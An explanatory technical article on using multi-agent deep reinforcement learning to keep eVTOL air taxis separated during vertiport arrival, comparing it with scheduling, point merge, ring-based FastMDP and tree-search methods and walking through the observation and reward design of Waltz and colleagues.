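# Decentralised deep reinforcement learning for aircraft separation in urban air mobility arrival, and its safety assurance

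## What is the arrival problem, and what would it mean to solve it without a controller?

Urban air mobility (UAM) means carrying passengers or cargo over cities in small, mostly electric aircraft. The typical vehicle is an eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically like a helicopter and, in many designs, cruises on wings. eVTOLs use vertiports rather than runways. A vertiport is a landing site with one or more pads, chargers, and an area where passengers board and get off. Aircraft fly between vertiports, and the airspace around each one is called its terminal airspace.

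The arrival problem is how to bring many aircraft into one terminal airspace, keep them apart, and land them one at a time. At a busy airport, a human controller does this by watching radar and giving instructions by radio. Researchers have studied whether air taxis could do it without a controller, with each aircraft steering by what it can observe, using a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation. Waltz, Okhrin and Schultz (2024), in *Self-organized free-flight arrival for urban air mobility*, built such a system for a single vertiport and tested it in simulation and on small drones.

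### Why arrival is the tight spot

Aircraft can spread out across a city's airspace between vertiports, but they converge on a point when they arrive. Waltz and colleagues, following earlier airspace studies, treat arrival as probably the most safety-critical phase of UAM because dense traffic must share a small, fixed landing capacity.

Assuming that only one aircraft may be in the landing zone at a time and that a landing takes 60 seconds, the vertiport can accept at most 60 aircraft an hour. If four aircraft arrive together, the last must wait three minutes to begin its landing. At 13 metres per second, it flies about 2.3 kilometres in that time, in a small circle of airspace that it shares with the others. If aircraft keep arriving every 15 seconds, the queue grows by three a minute however well they steer, so somebody has to slow the inflow.

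Waiting also drains the battery. An eVTOL can usually hover, but hovering uses power much faster than forward flight, where the air moving past the aircraft helps to hold it up. Waltz and colleagues assume that their aircraft cannot hover at all, so each one must keep moving while it waits.

An arrival system therefore has to meet two requirements that can conflict. It must keep the distance between aircraft, called separation, at or above a required minimum; any breach of that minimum is a loss of separation. It must also land every aircraft before its battery runs low. Computer scientists call this second kind of requirement liveness, meaning that something required eventually happens. Aircraft that circled far apart indefinitely would maintain separation but fail the liveness requirement, because they would never land.

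### Where the industry stands

No eVTOL has a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and nobody bought an air taxi ticket in 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). A type certificate is the regulator's finding that an aircraft design meets its safety rules, and routine commercial service in the United States requires one. The operating rules are ready, since the FAA has finished updating its regulations for powered-lift aircraft, the category that includes eVTOLs, according to its *Advanced Air Mobility* page.

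Air taxi launch dates have slipped repeatedly. Uber's air taxi division expected to start service in 2023. Joby Aviation, the Californian manufacturer that bought the division, then aimed for 2024, and the industry's targets later moved to 2025 and 2026. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reports that Joby and its rival Archer now aim for 2027. Joby expects FAA pilots to begin training on its aircraft in the first half of that year. The certification flight tests come after that, and the company says they typically take six to 18 months. Archer had yet to make a piloted transition from hover to wing-borne flight.

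A federal trial, the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, has begun. It pairs state and local governments with manufacturers and operators, and lets them fly real missions before their aircraft have type certificates. Eight projects now span 28 states. The first missions, in July 2026, carried a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore, though the aircraft was an electric aeroplane that uses a runway, not an eVTOL. *eIPP Flight Operations Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the programme will run for at least three years and that the FAA plans to use its data in writing regulations.

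China is further along in certification. EHang's EH216-S, a pilotless passenger eVTOL, has Chinese type, production and airworthiness certificates, and an EHang joint venture has a certificate to operate it. 闫 (2026), in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*, gives the company's count of more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in the city of Hefei. But selling tickets to the public requires one more approval, which was delayed after a serious accident in June involving a different type of light aircraft, one with a pilot, according to 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, a report in a Chinese business daily.

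Learned, decentralised arrival is still research, and companies now prepare arrivals quite differently. AIN's *Joby and Beta Kick Off Florida eIPP Flights* (2026) describes how Joby spent two years working out routes and procedures for a November 2026 flight to a vertiport beside Orlando's international airport, using simulations with the FAA, NASA, the airport authority and Orlando's own controllers. That approach suits a handful of flights, but the industry expects automation for dense traffic. SkyGrid and Wisk's *Enabling Scalable Urban Air Mobility Through Automated Flight Rules* (2026), a white paper from two companies with a commercial interest in automation, argues that controllers could not safely carry the extra workload and that automated traffic management systems should handle most air taxi traffic, leaving controllers the strategic decisions. Whether that automation should sit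 in one system on the ground or in every aircraft is a separate question.

### Three layers of protection

Aviation relies on several mechanisms to keep aircraft from hitting each other. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, distinguishes three layers in its *ATM Operational Concept Document* (ATM stands for air traffic management).

Strategic conflict management works in advance, through schedules, routes and limits on demand, for example by holding an air taxi on the ground when its destination is full. Separation provision keeps aircraft in flight at least the required minimum distance apart, through small turns or speed changes made early enough. Collision avoidance is used when separation has already failed. Airliners carry a device that issues instructions to the pilots to climb or descend immediately.

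The network of Waltz and colleagues belongs to the middle layer and can change only an aircraft's heading. They exclude sudden changes of altitude, which they treat as an emergency measure, and they expect pre-arrival management to advise aircraft still in cruise on when to arrive. Even a fully successful version would therefore need a working layer on either side.

IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, has cautioned that designers must respect the different nature of the three layers. The warning matters for learned systems because designers may be tempted to use one network both to space out traffic and to make last-second escapes. A single fault could then disable both layers, although the escape layer exists to catch failures in spacing.

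ICAO's concept makes a human responsible for managing the system, monitoring it and intervening when necessary. Waltz and colleagues also expect some form of arrival control around vertiports. "Without a controller" is therefore best read narrowly, to mean that no person or central computer issues the individual turns. Someone may still decide how many aircraft come in and whether to close the pad.

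### Three choices in any design

Waltz and colleagues sort the possible designs by three choices, a scheme they take from earlier work by Yang and Wei.

In a centralised design, a single controller gathers all the information and sends a command to each aircraft. In a decentralised design, each aircraft chooses its own action based on its local observation, which is what it can sense or receive about itself and nearby traffic.

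A planning method for separating aircraft fixes whole paths before they are flown, while a reactive method chooses the next move from the aircraft's current positions and repeats this a moment later.

And aircraft can communicate or not. In a communicating design they exchange intentions or negotiate plans. In a non-communicating one they do neither, although each still has to learn the others' positions and speeds somehow. (Waltz and colleagues' own word for a design without communication is "non-cooperative".)

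These choices are largely independent of each other. For example, researchers have built aircraft that each plan their own trajectory and then broadcast it. Scheduling methods, which compute a landing time for every arrival, usually plan centrally, while other methods impose order through rings of airspace that aircraft must pass one by one. Waltz and colleagues chose a decentralised, reactive approach without communication, the combination that relies least on shared systems.

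The first argument for decentralised control is that it scales better, because each aircraft solves only its own problem. A central planner can in principle find the best solution for the traffic as a whole, but the computation required grows very quickly with the number of aircraft. Ten aircraft can land in 3,628,800 different orders, and the planner must also find paths that keep all 45 pairs apart. Good algorithms avoid checking every order, but computation time still becomes prohibitive for large systems.

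Resilience is the other main argument. If the central computer or its radio link fails, every aircraft loses its guidance at once, whereas if one aircraft's computer fails, the others can still steer. The aircraft don't communicate with each other, for a similar reason. Waltz and colleagues grant that sharing intentions would make the problem easier and the operation safer. But reliable radio links are hard to guarantee, so the aircraft need a method that works without communication.

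The drawback of decentralisation is that no one has a global view. Aircraft that each do what looks best from their own position may produce a traffic pattern that is poor for all of them, and none of them can see it. Agreement is also harder. Under the landing rule of Waltz and colleagues, the aircraft nearest the landing zone goes next, and each aircraft can work out for itself whether it is the nearest. With perfect information they all reach the same answer, but if two aircraft are 400 and 402 metres away and their position errors are a few metres, both may conclude that it is their turn, or neither may. A central sequencer can also misjudge which aircraft is nearer, but it uses a single set of position estimates, so it will not give two aircraft the same slot because of conflicting estimates.

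The resilience argument also applies only to hardware that fails in one aircraft at a time. If all aircraft run copies of the same network (parameter sharing), they all share its flaws, and a situation that triggers a flaw in one aircraft may well trigger it in its neighbour. The pad also remains a single point of failure under any design, because a disabled aircraft on it stops every landing and those still in the air need somewhere else to land.

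None of this settles the choice in general, but it does shift the burden of proof. The safe behaviour of a decentralised system has to emerge from many separate decisions without being written down anywhere, so someone has to show that it does emerge.

### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

Writing those decision rules by hand is hard because a rule that works for two aircraft can fail for twelve. Reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error. An agent (here an aircraft) acts in an environment (here a simulated airspace) and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise its total reward.

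The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states, where a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as the position, speed and heading of every aircraft. A is the set of actions, for instance a turn of up to five degrees to either side. P gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. R gives the reward. The last symbol, γ (gamma), is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A policy, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

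E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count in the current decision. Waltz and colleagues simulate in one-second steps and give a reward of −10 (before weighting) whenever another aircraft is within 100 metres. Suppose the present heading leads to that penalty in 30 seconds. If γ is 0.99, the penalty now counts for 10 × 0.99³⁰, or about 7.4 points. If γ is 0.9, it counts for about 0.4, so it has little effect on the chosen heading until much later.

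Under this formula, a penalty discourages unsafe actions but does not forbid them. If a short cut towards the pad earns 2 points and carries a one-in-ten chance of a 10-point penalty, its expected value is 2 − 1 = 1, and a policy that maximises expected return takes the short cut. Raising the penalty makes such choices rarer but does not guarantee that the policy will never make them.

Many algorithms train two kinds of function side by side, and the one in the vertiport system is among them. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates how good an action is, by a quantity called the Q-value: Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, give the classic rule for learning such values:

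Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small learning rate. Suppose the current estimate for some turn is 4. The aircraft makes the turn, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state whose best action has an estimated value of 5. With γ at 0.9, the new estimate from this step is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The current estimate is 1.5 lower, so with α at 0.1 it rises by 0.15 to 4.15. Over millions of such corrections, information about a distant conflict reaches the estimate for the early turn that would have prevented it.

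In the simplest version of the method, a table holds one value for each pair of state and action. A table is impractical when distances and bearings vary continuously, so deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to approximate the values, the policy, or both. In an actor-critic method, the actor selects actions and the critic estimates their value. Training adjusts the actor's parameters towards actions with higher estimated values. The critic is trained using the value of the action the actor would select in the next state, which replaces the maximum in the formula. After training, the aircraft needs only the actor.

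A real aircraft does not know the state, although this account has assumed that it does. Its sensor readings are noisy and late, and none of them directly shows what another aircraft is about to do. The model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set O of possible observations and a function Z that gives the probability of each one. The policy must then choose actions from observations alone. Two situations that require different actions can produce the same observation, and a policy that uses only the current observation cannot tell them apart. Memory helps somewhat, because a few seconds of past observations may show that the other aircraft has begun to turn.

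### When everyone is learning at once

Several aircraft learning together face a difficulty that a single aircraft does not. Suppose two aircraft, A and B, are flying head-on at the same height, and each must turn left or right. They pass safely if both turn to their own right or both turn to their own left. If one turns right and the other left, they move towards the same side and come into conflict. Let a safe pass be worth 1 point and a conflict −10.

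In independent learning, each aircraft trains its own policy and treats the other as part of the environment. Suppose B turns right nine times in ten. Turning right is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 to A on average, against −8.9 for turning left, so A learns to turn right. But B is also learning, and if it comes to turn left nine times in ten, the two values swap. What A learned is now badly wrong, although nothing about the air or the aircraft has changed. Razzaghi and colleagues describe this as non-stationarity, meaning that the environment appears to shift because the other agents in it keep learning. Waltz and colleagues rule the method out partly because it typically assumes a fixed number of agents, while aircraft enter and leave a terminal airspace all the time.

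A fully central learner avoids the shifting target by choosing both turns together, from four possible combinations. With 30 aircraft and two options each, there are more than a billion combinations. This approach also requires a central controller, both in training and in flight.

Central training with decentralised execution is the compromise. Training happens in a simulator where all information is available, so the critic can use both aircraft's observations and actions. It learns that right-and-right is worth 1 and right-and-left is worth −10. These values stay the same when B's policy changes, so they give A's actor a steady signal. In flight there is no critic, and each actor uses its own aircraft's local observation.

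Parameter sharing solves the head-on case even more simply. The encounter looks the same from both aircraft, so two copies of one deterministic network produce the same turn, and the aircraft pass safely without communicating. The method also works for any number of aircraft, since each new one runs another copy.

Waltz and colleagues use parameter sharing and class their system as central training with decentralised execution. The label is a little loose compared with the two-aircraft critic, because their critic receives only the actor's local observation and that aircraft's own action, not the actions of the others. Training is central in the sense that all aircraft use a single set of parameters. The other aircraft still change their behaviour during training, but in step with the learner, because they run the same network.

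In this example, both aircraft turning right works as well as both turning left, so which convention a network learns can depend on chance events in training. Two fleets trained separately could learn opposite conventions and, even if each was faultless among its own aircraft, turn into each other's path the first time they met.

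## How can arrivals be organised without learning?

An airspace designer can keep aircraft from following conflicting conventions by setting one for all of them in advance. The designer may assign each aircraft a landing time, fix the path, or choose the direction in which everyone circles the pad. Other methods use a model of the traffic to compute each turn in flight. None of these methods needs training, and a learned policy has to be compared with them.

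### Computing a landing time for every aircraft

In central scheduling, a coordinator gives each aircraft a required time of arrival. Kleinbekman, Mitici and Wei (2018), in *eVTOL Arrival Sequencing and Scheduling for On-Demand Urban Air Mobility*, wrote the task as a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Stripped to its core, it reads:

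minimise the sum of (tₚ − eₚ) over all aircraft p

subject to eₚ ≤ tₚ ≤ lₚ for every aircraft, and a gap of at least 90 seconds between any two landings

Here tₚ is the landing time the program must choose, eₚ is the earliest time at which aircraft p can land, and lₚ is the latest time its battery allows. Either aircraft of a pair may go first, so the program also needs a yes-or-no variable for their order. Let s be 1 if p lands before q, and 0 otherwise. The spacing rule is then

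tₚ ≥ t_q + 90 − M·s

where M is a very large number. If q lands first, s is 0 and p must follow at least 90 seconds later. If p lands first, M makes the right-hand side so small that the constraint has no effect, and a mirror-image constraint holds q back instead.

Three aircraft are few enough to schedule by hand. Suppose A can land from 300 seconds onwards, B from 330 and C from 350. A and B have enough charge to land as late as 600 seconds, but C must land by 450.

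| Order | Landing times (s) | Total delay (s) | C down by 450 s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 300, 390, 480 | 190 | no |
| A, C, B | 300, 390, 480 | 190 | yes |
| B, A, C | 330, 420, 510 | 280 | no |
| B, C, A | 330, 420, 510 | 280 | yes |
| C, A, B | 350, 440, 530 | 340 | yes |
| C, B, A | 350, 440, 530 | 340 | yes |

The best workable order is A, C, B. First come, first served would have kept C in the air too long. Landing C before B makes B wait 90 seconds longer and C 90 seconds less, so the total delay doesn't change. The pad is used at the same three times in either order. If a fourth aircraft can land only between 370 and 435 seconds, no order can serve both it and C, and the solver detects this while the aircraft are still minutes away from the pad.

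The full program also chooses between two approach fixes, waypoints 400 metres from the pad. In a ten-aircraft test by Kleinbekman and colleagues, an aircraft with 14% charge landed without delay, while one with 25% charge that was due earlier waited 185 seconds and landed after it. Computation time limited how many aircraft the program could schedule. On a desktop processor, 40 aircraft took 79 seconds and 80 aircraft took 5,333 seconds, or almost an hour and a half. Doubling the traffic raised the number of aircraft pairs to put in order from 780 to 3,160.

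The usual remedy is to plan a short period at a time. In *Rolling-horizon electric vertical takeoff and landing arrival scheduling*, Kleinbekman, Mitici and Wei (2019) optimised arrivals within a time window, fixed the landing times in its first part, and then moved the window forward. They also added a second landing pad and a hard constraint that every aircraft land with at least 10% charge. Each calculation took 5.7 seconds on average for a five-minute planning period, compared with 510 seconds for a 20-minute one.

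Over a simulated day of traffic in Houston, the average delay peaked at 50 seconds in the afternoon rush, and the longest delay for any aircraft was 309 seconds. Both average and maximum delays were lower than under first come, first served. But the delays were very sensitive to the assumed spacing and demand. Widening the spacing from 90 to 100 seconds raised peak-hour delays by up to 75%, and 10% more demand nearly doubled them.

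### Planning one aircraft at a time

An emergency or a change of wind can make a schedule out of date within seconds. *Real-time Priority-aware UAS Arrival Planning Framework for Multi-layer UTM* (Mohapatra, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives up the guarantee of an optimal schedule in order to replan quickly. (UAS are drones, and UTM is traffic management for them.) The terminal airspace is a funnel with two rings above the pad. The outer ring, 500 metres from the centre, has eight holding slots, and the inner ring, at 200 metres, has four. Each drone holds in an outer slot for at least 10 seconds, descends to an inner slot, holds there for at least 10 more, and then lands. A slot must stay empty for 15 seconds between drones, and only one drone at a time may fly towards each slot or towards the pad.

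The planner sorts the drones by priority and then by arrival time. It finds the best plan for the first drone and reserves it, then fits each later drone around the reservations already made. When a drone arrives, the wind changes or someone requests an emergency landing, the planner replans the rest of each flight.

This greedy method can miss a workable schedule. In the three-aircraft example, a planner working in arrival order would book A at 300 seconds and B at 390, leaving no time for C. C would get a slot only if somebody had noticed its low battery and raised its priority beforehand.

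Mohapatra and colleagues ran the same 12 arrivals four times, with and without a wind of one metre per second and with and without priority for drone 9. Their published averages for the priority cases count drone 9 five times, because its weight in the objective is five. Plain averages, calculated from their list of individual times, are a fairer measure of the time lost by giving drone 9 priority.

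| Drone 9 has priority? | Wind? | Published average (s) | Plain average (s) | Drone 9 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 189 | 189 | 232 |
| yes | no | 248 | 200 | 142 |
| no | yes | 193 | 193 | 230 |
| yes | yes | 283 | 240 | 128 |

Without wind, priority let drone 9 land 90 seconds sooner and raised the average landing time by only 11 seconds. With wind, priority caused much longer delays for other drones. Drone 6 was delayed the most, taking 405 seconds to land instead of 202.

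This airspace can handle at most about 64 landings an hour, because the last leg takes 55.9 seconds in still air and only one drone may be on it at a time. The planner's minimum of 30 seconds between landings would by itself allow 120. In 300 simulated hours with a drone arriving every 60 seconds on average, close to the limit of 64 an hour, landing times spread widely and some drones waited a very long time. A third ring reduced the spread but lengthened every flight.

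### Point merge

Point merge, used at conventional airports, orders arrivals without a solver. Arriving aircraft fly along an arc around a single merge point. Once the aircraft ahead is far enough along, the controller tells the next one to turn straight towards the merge point. Because the remaining distance is about the same from anywhere on the arc, two aircraft that turn 90 seconds apart and fly at the same speed reach the merge point about 90 seconds apart.

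Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, introduced point merge in 2006 as an alternative to vectoring, in which controllers steer each aircraft with a series of headings. According to *Testing Applicability of Point Merge Systems for Göteborg Landvetter Airport*, 44 airports in 20 countries use point merge, and it makes spacing near the runway much more regular.

The arc also limits how much delay the procedure can absorb. At 13 metres per second an aircraft reaches the end of a two-kilometre arc in about 154 seconds, and if its turn has not come by then, it has to hold somewhere else.

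Chang and colleagues (2026) applied point merge to vertiports in *Vertiport arrival airspace design, analysis, and capacity assessment*. Mohapatra and colleagues group this work with studies that assess capacity but largely predefine how aircraft move through the arrival corridor. They consider this a limitation, though predefined movement also makes the spacing easy to predict. Waltz and colleagues' learned free-flight design extends point merge to a full circle and removes the fixed arc and the controller's instruction to turn.

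### Rings, with decisions made on board

Bertram and Wei (2020) removed the controller's turn instructions but kept the structure. As Waltz and colleagues describe the design, aircraft enter through gates and move inwards through a series of rings to the landing zone. The designer fixes the number of rings and the direction of travel, and may put the rings at different altitudes. Aircraft land in the order they entered. *Multi-Aircraft Scheduling Optimization in Urban Environments* (Zhang, Qin and Zhang, 2024) credits the design with significantly lower delays in dense traffic.

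Aircraft have much more time to react when they travel in the same direction. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 13 metres per second each close a 100-metre gap in under four seconds. If both circle the same way, an aircraft flying at 13 metres per second takes 50 seconds to close the same gap to one ahead flying at 11.

Within the rings, each aircraft steers by solving a Markov decision process at every step. *A Fast Markov Decision Process-Based Algorithm for Collision Avoidance* (Bertram, Wei and Zambreno, 2022) describes this method, called FastMDP. It calculates the value of each state with a formula instead of repeatedly correcting estimates. If the only reward is r at the destination, a state d steps away is worth γᵈ·r, where γ is the discount factor. The destination forms a peak of value that slopes away on all sides. Each neighbouring aircraft forms a "risk well", a dip of the same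 shape that stops at a set radius. The algorithm works out where each available turn would take the aircraft, adds the values of the peak and the deepest well at that place, and picks the turn with the highest sum.

Suppose the destination is worth 200, a neighbour's well is 100 deep, and γ is 0.99. Flying straight leaves the aircraft 50 steps from the destination and five steps from the neighbour, for a value of 121.0 − 95.1 = 25.9. A left turn leaves it 53 steps from the destination and outside the well, for a value of 117.4, so it turns left.

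The computation grows only in proportion to the number of actions times the number of neighbours, which suits the slow, low-power processors common in avionics. However, Bertram and colleagues prove the formula for positive rewards only. The result is an approximation once wells, the negative rewards that keep aircraft apart, are included.

### Searching ahead

Monte Carlo tree search also needs no training, but it looks ahead by simulation. Yang and Wei (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Computational Guidance with Separation Assurance for Autonomous Urban Air Mobility*, applied it to cruising air taxis. Every five seconds, each aircraft chooses to turn left at five degrees per second, turn right at the same rate, or fly straight. To choose, its computer simulates many possible futures and stores them as a tree, in which each branch is an action. At each step down the tree it follows the action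 with the highest value of

average reward so far + 2C√(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where n counts visits to the situation, nⱼ counts tries of action j, and C is 1/√2. The second term stops the search from settling too early. After 100 visits it adds 0.48 to an action already tried 80 times and 1.36 to one tried only ten times.

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of decisions the search looks ahead. With three actions to choose from, six decisions (30 seconds of flight) give 3⁶ = 729 sequences for one aircraft. If the aircraft can also speed up or slow down at each decision, it has nine actions and 9⁶ = 531,441 sequences. The search can stop whenever time runs out, but with nine actions it will have sampled a much smaller share of the sequences. Yang and Wei therefore left out changes of speed and altitude.

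Other aircraft multiply the possibilities again. Yang and Wei avoid this by having the aircraft decide in turn. The first searches as if all the others will fly straight, then sends its choice by radio. The second searches with that choice fixed, then sends its own. Computing time then grows only linearly with the number of aircraft, but above 15 aircraft it was still too long for real-time use, so Yang and Wei divided the airspace into sectors.

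Tree search depends heavily on those messages. Bertram and colleagues compared it with FastMDP in ten simulations of about 33 hours each, with 30 to 40 aircraft usually in the air. They counted a loss of separation when two aircraft came within 926 metres of each other, and a near mid-air collision when they came within 150 metres. When tree search had no messages and had to guess what the other aircraft would do, FastMDP had fewer of both. Tree search did slightly better only when it knew the other aircraft's choices perfectly, which would require a radio link with no delay and no lost messages.

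### What can be checked before anyone flies

| Method | Holds by construction | Needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint schedule | Planned spacing at fixes and pad; battery limits | Coordinator, data link, accurate arrival times | Lost link, false or missed times, slow solver |
| One-at-a-time planner | No overlapping bookings; a cap on time in the air | The same, with less computing | Misses a workable plan; long waits for low priority |
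| Point merge | Landing order; spacing at equal speeds | Controller, fixed arcs | Arc fills up |
| Rings with FastMDP | Direction of travel; order of rings | Neighbours' positions, modest onboard computer | Approximate values lead to a bad turn |
| Tree search | Only the limits on each turn | Neighbours' positions, messages in turn, fast onboard computer | Lost messages; search ends too soon |

A schedule is easy to check without trusting the software that produced it. Forty landings on one pad have 39 gaps, and subtracting consecutive landing times shows whether each gap is at least 90 seconds. Forty more comparisons show whether every aircraft lands before its battery limit, and therefore whether the plan satisfies liveness.

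Some rules also make it possible to calculate a maximum wait. If aircraft land in order of arrival and each landing takes 60 seconds, an aircraft with five ahead of it starts its landing within five minutes, as long as those ahead are ready when their turns come. The nearest-first rule of Waltz and colleagues gives no such limit, because new arrivals can keep getting closer to the pad than an aircraft that is already waiting.

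The weights of a trained network determine only how one aircraft turns in response to one observation, so nobody can read a minimum gap, a longest wait or a landing order from them. Finding the gaps and waits requires simulation or a separate mathematical analysis.

However, these calculations assume that aircraft follow the plan, and they may not. In the two-pad design of Kleinbekman and colleagues, the final vertical descent is 200 metres at 2.9 metres per second, which takes about 69 seconds. With 90-second spacing, an aircraft that starts down more than 21 seconds late will still be descending when the next aircraft, if on time, arrives above it. The program also enforces spacing only at the approach fixes and the pad, so something else has to keep aircraft apart on the 3.5 kilometres before the fixes.

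Avoiding learning does not guarantee separation either. FastMDP and tree search can trade separation for progress, just as a policy trained on rewards can. With FastMDP, an engineer can at least trace a bad turn in a few steps, by recomputing the peak and every well and finding which one made the difference.

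## How does a learned arrival policy work?

In the arrival system of Waltz and colleagues, a trained network replaces the arcs, rings and value formulas used in the methods without learning. The designers still set by hand the shape of the airspace, what each aircraft observes, how sharply it can turn, and which outcomes earn or lose reward. After training, the aircraft circle the pad in one direction, although none of those choices requires it.

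### The airspace and the controls

The landing zone is a circle with a radius of 200 metres around the vertiport, and the terminal airspace extends to 800 metres. Aircraft enter through four gates, in the north, east, south and west, and may then fly anywhere in the ring between the two circles. The ring contains no obstacles, since European design guidance for vertiports calls for clear surroundings. All arriving aircraft fly at one altitude, and departing aircraft stay below them. Waltz and colleagues count an incident when two aircraft come within 100 metres of each other, and an accident when they come within 10 metres.

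When the landing zone is free, the nearest aircraft gets the entrance signal, a yes-or-no input that indicates its turn to land. The zone then stays closed to all other aircraft for 60 seconds. This nearest-first rule is not part of the network, so an operator could replace it with first come, first served or lowest battery first, provided the aircraft had the necessary data. The policy controls the aircraft only up to the edge of the landing zone, and something else has to control the landing.

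The simulated aircraft is a small camera drone, the DJI Mavic Pro, flying at 10 to 16 metres per second. Once a second, the policy outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and the heading changes accordingly:

new heading = old heading + a × 5°

At 13 metres per second, an aircraft that can turn at most 5 degrees (0.0873 radians) per second has a minimum turning radius of 13 / 0.0873, or about 149 metres. A full circle at this radius takes 72 seconds and is 298 metres across, about half the width of the ring. Turning at its maximum rate, the aircraft needs about 14 seconds to move 100 metres to the side of its old path. It cannot brake, hover or climb, so the policy has to start resolving a conflict well before the aircraft are close.

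### What each aircraft observes

An observation consists of three numbers about the aircraft itself and six about each of the others.

| About | Quantity | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | Direction of the vertiport, relative to its own heading | divided by 180° |
| Itself | Distance to the centre of the vertiport | divided by 1,000 m |
| Itself | Entrance signal | 1 for yes, −1 for no |
| Each neighbour | Distance | divided by 1,000 m |
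| Each neighbour | Direction, relative to its own heading | divided by 180° |
| Each neighbour | Difference in speed | divided by 6 m/s |
| Each neighbour | Difference in heading | divided by 180° |
| Each neighbour | Distance at the closest point of approach | divided by 100 m |
| Each neighbour | Time to the closest point of approach | divided by 60 s |

With 12 aircraft in the airspace, each one observes 3 + 11 × 6 = 69 numbers. Scaling brings quantities in metres, seconds and degrees to similar sizes, which makes the network easier to train.

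The closest point of approach is where two aircraft would be nearest to each other if both kept their present course and speed. Let p be the neighbour's position relative to the observing aircraft, and v its relative velocity. Then

time to closest approach = −(p · v) / |v|²

distance at closest approach = |p + v × time|

Suppose an aircraft is flying north at 13 metres per second, and a neighbour 300 metres further north and 200 metres to the east is flying west at the same speed. Relative to the observer, the neighbour moves 13 metres south and 13 metres west each second. The time is (13 × 300 + 13 × 200) / (13² + 13²) = 6,500 / 338, or 19.2 seconds. By then the neighbour will be 50 metres to the north and 50 metres to the west, a distance of 71 metres. The two aircraft are 361 metres apart now but heading for an incident. The network receives this neighbour as the six numbers 0.361, 0.187,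 0, −0.5, 0.707 and 0.321. (If two aircraft fly at the same speed on the same heading, |v| is zero and the formula fails, so a program needs a special case for it.)

The forecast assumes straight flight, which is wrong for aircraft that are circling. Waltz and colleagues acknowledge this but kept the two forecast values because the policy performed better with them. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) describes another weakness. Two ships close together on nearly the same course seem safe because their closest approach is far in the future or long past. If one turns slightly, their closest approach may suddenly be seconds away. Aircraft following each other around a pad are often in that position, and the observation covers this case by including the plain distance between them.

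The observation includes every other aircraft in the airspace, so "local" is a loose term for it. It leaves out their entrance signals, so a waiting aircraft's network must infer from positions and movements which aircraft is about to land. It also omits battery charge, time spent waiting and the aircraft's own speed. Every direction is relative to the aircraft's own heading, so rotating the whole scene by 90 degrees does not change the observation. What the policy learns about traffic on the north side therefore applies equally on the east side.

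### What the reward pays for

The reward has four terms. D is the distance to the nearest other aircraft and d is the distance to the centre of the vertiport, both in metres.

- **Proximity:** −10 if D ≤ 100, otherwise −5 × exp(−(D − 100)² / 160.5²)
- **Goal:** (previous d − present d) / 10 with the entrance signal on; −5 with the signal off and d ≤ 200; otherwise 0
- **Airspace:** −5 if d ≥ 1,000, otherwise 0
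- **Comfort:** −a⁴

Waltz and colleagues tried out different weights and settled on these:

reward = 3/7 × proximity + 3/7 × goal + 2/7 × airspace + 2/7 × comfort

Take an aircraft with the signal on, flying straight towards the pad at 13 metres per second. It gets 13 metres closer each second, which earns 1.3 points before weighting and 0.56 after. It isn't turning, so the comfort term is zero. The proximity term has the same weight as the goal term, so the two cancel when

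5 × exp(−(D − 100)² / 160.5²) = 1.3

Solving for D gives 100 + 160.5 × √ln(5 / 1.3), or about 286 metres. If the nearest aircraft is closer than that, the approach loses points in that second. Continuing may still be the best choice, because turning away would give up the progress and might not increase the distance.

| Situation, for one second | Weighted reward |
|---|---|
| Straight approach at 13 m/s, signal on | +0.56 |
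| Sharpest possible turn | −0.29 |
| Nearest aircraft at 300 m | −0.45 |
| Nearest aircraft at 200 m | −1.45 |
| More than 1,000 m from the vertiport | −1.43 |
| In the landing zone with the signal off | −2.14 |
| Nearest aircraft within 100 m | −4.29 |

The penalty for entering the landing zone out of turn is half the penalty for an incident. An aircraft hemmed in by traffic can therefore earn a higher reward by cutting through the zone. An operator who considered that unacceptable would have to change the reward weights or block the manoeuvre by other means.

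The proximity term counts only the nearest aircraft and applies the same penalty at any distance below 100 metres. It does not include the 10-metre accident threshold, so a second spent 5 metres from another aircraft is penalised as much as one spent 95 metres away. A closer pass still receives a larger total penalty because the aircraft spend longer within 100 metres of each other. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each at 13 metres per second, are within that range for 7.7 seconds if they pass through the same point and 2.4 seconds if they pass 95 metres apart.

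The fourth power in the comfort term makes the penalty for gentle turns very small. Reversing course at the full five degrees per second takes 36 seconds and incurs a penalty of 10.3 points, while turning at half that rate takes 72 seconds but reduces the penalty to 1.3 points.

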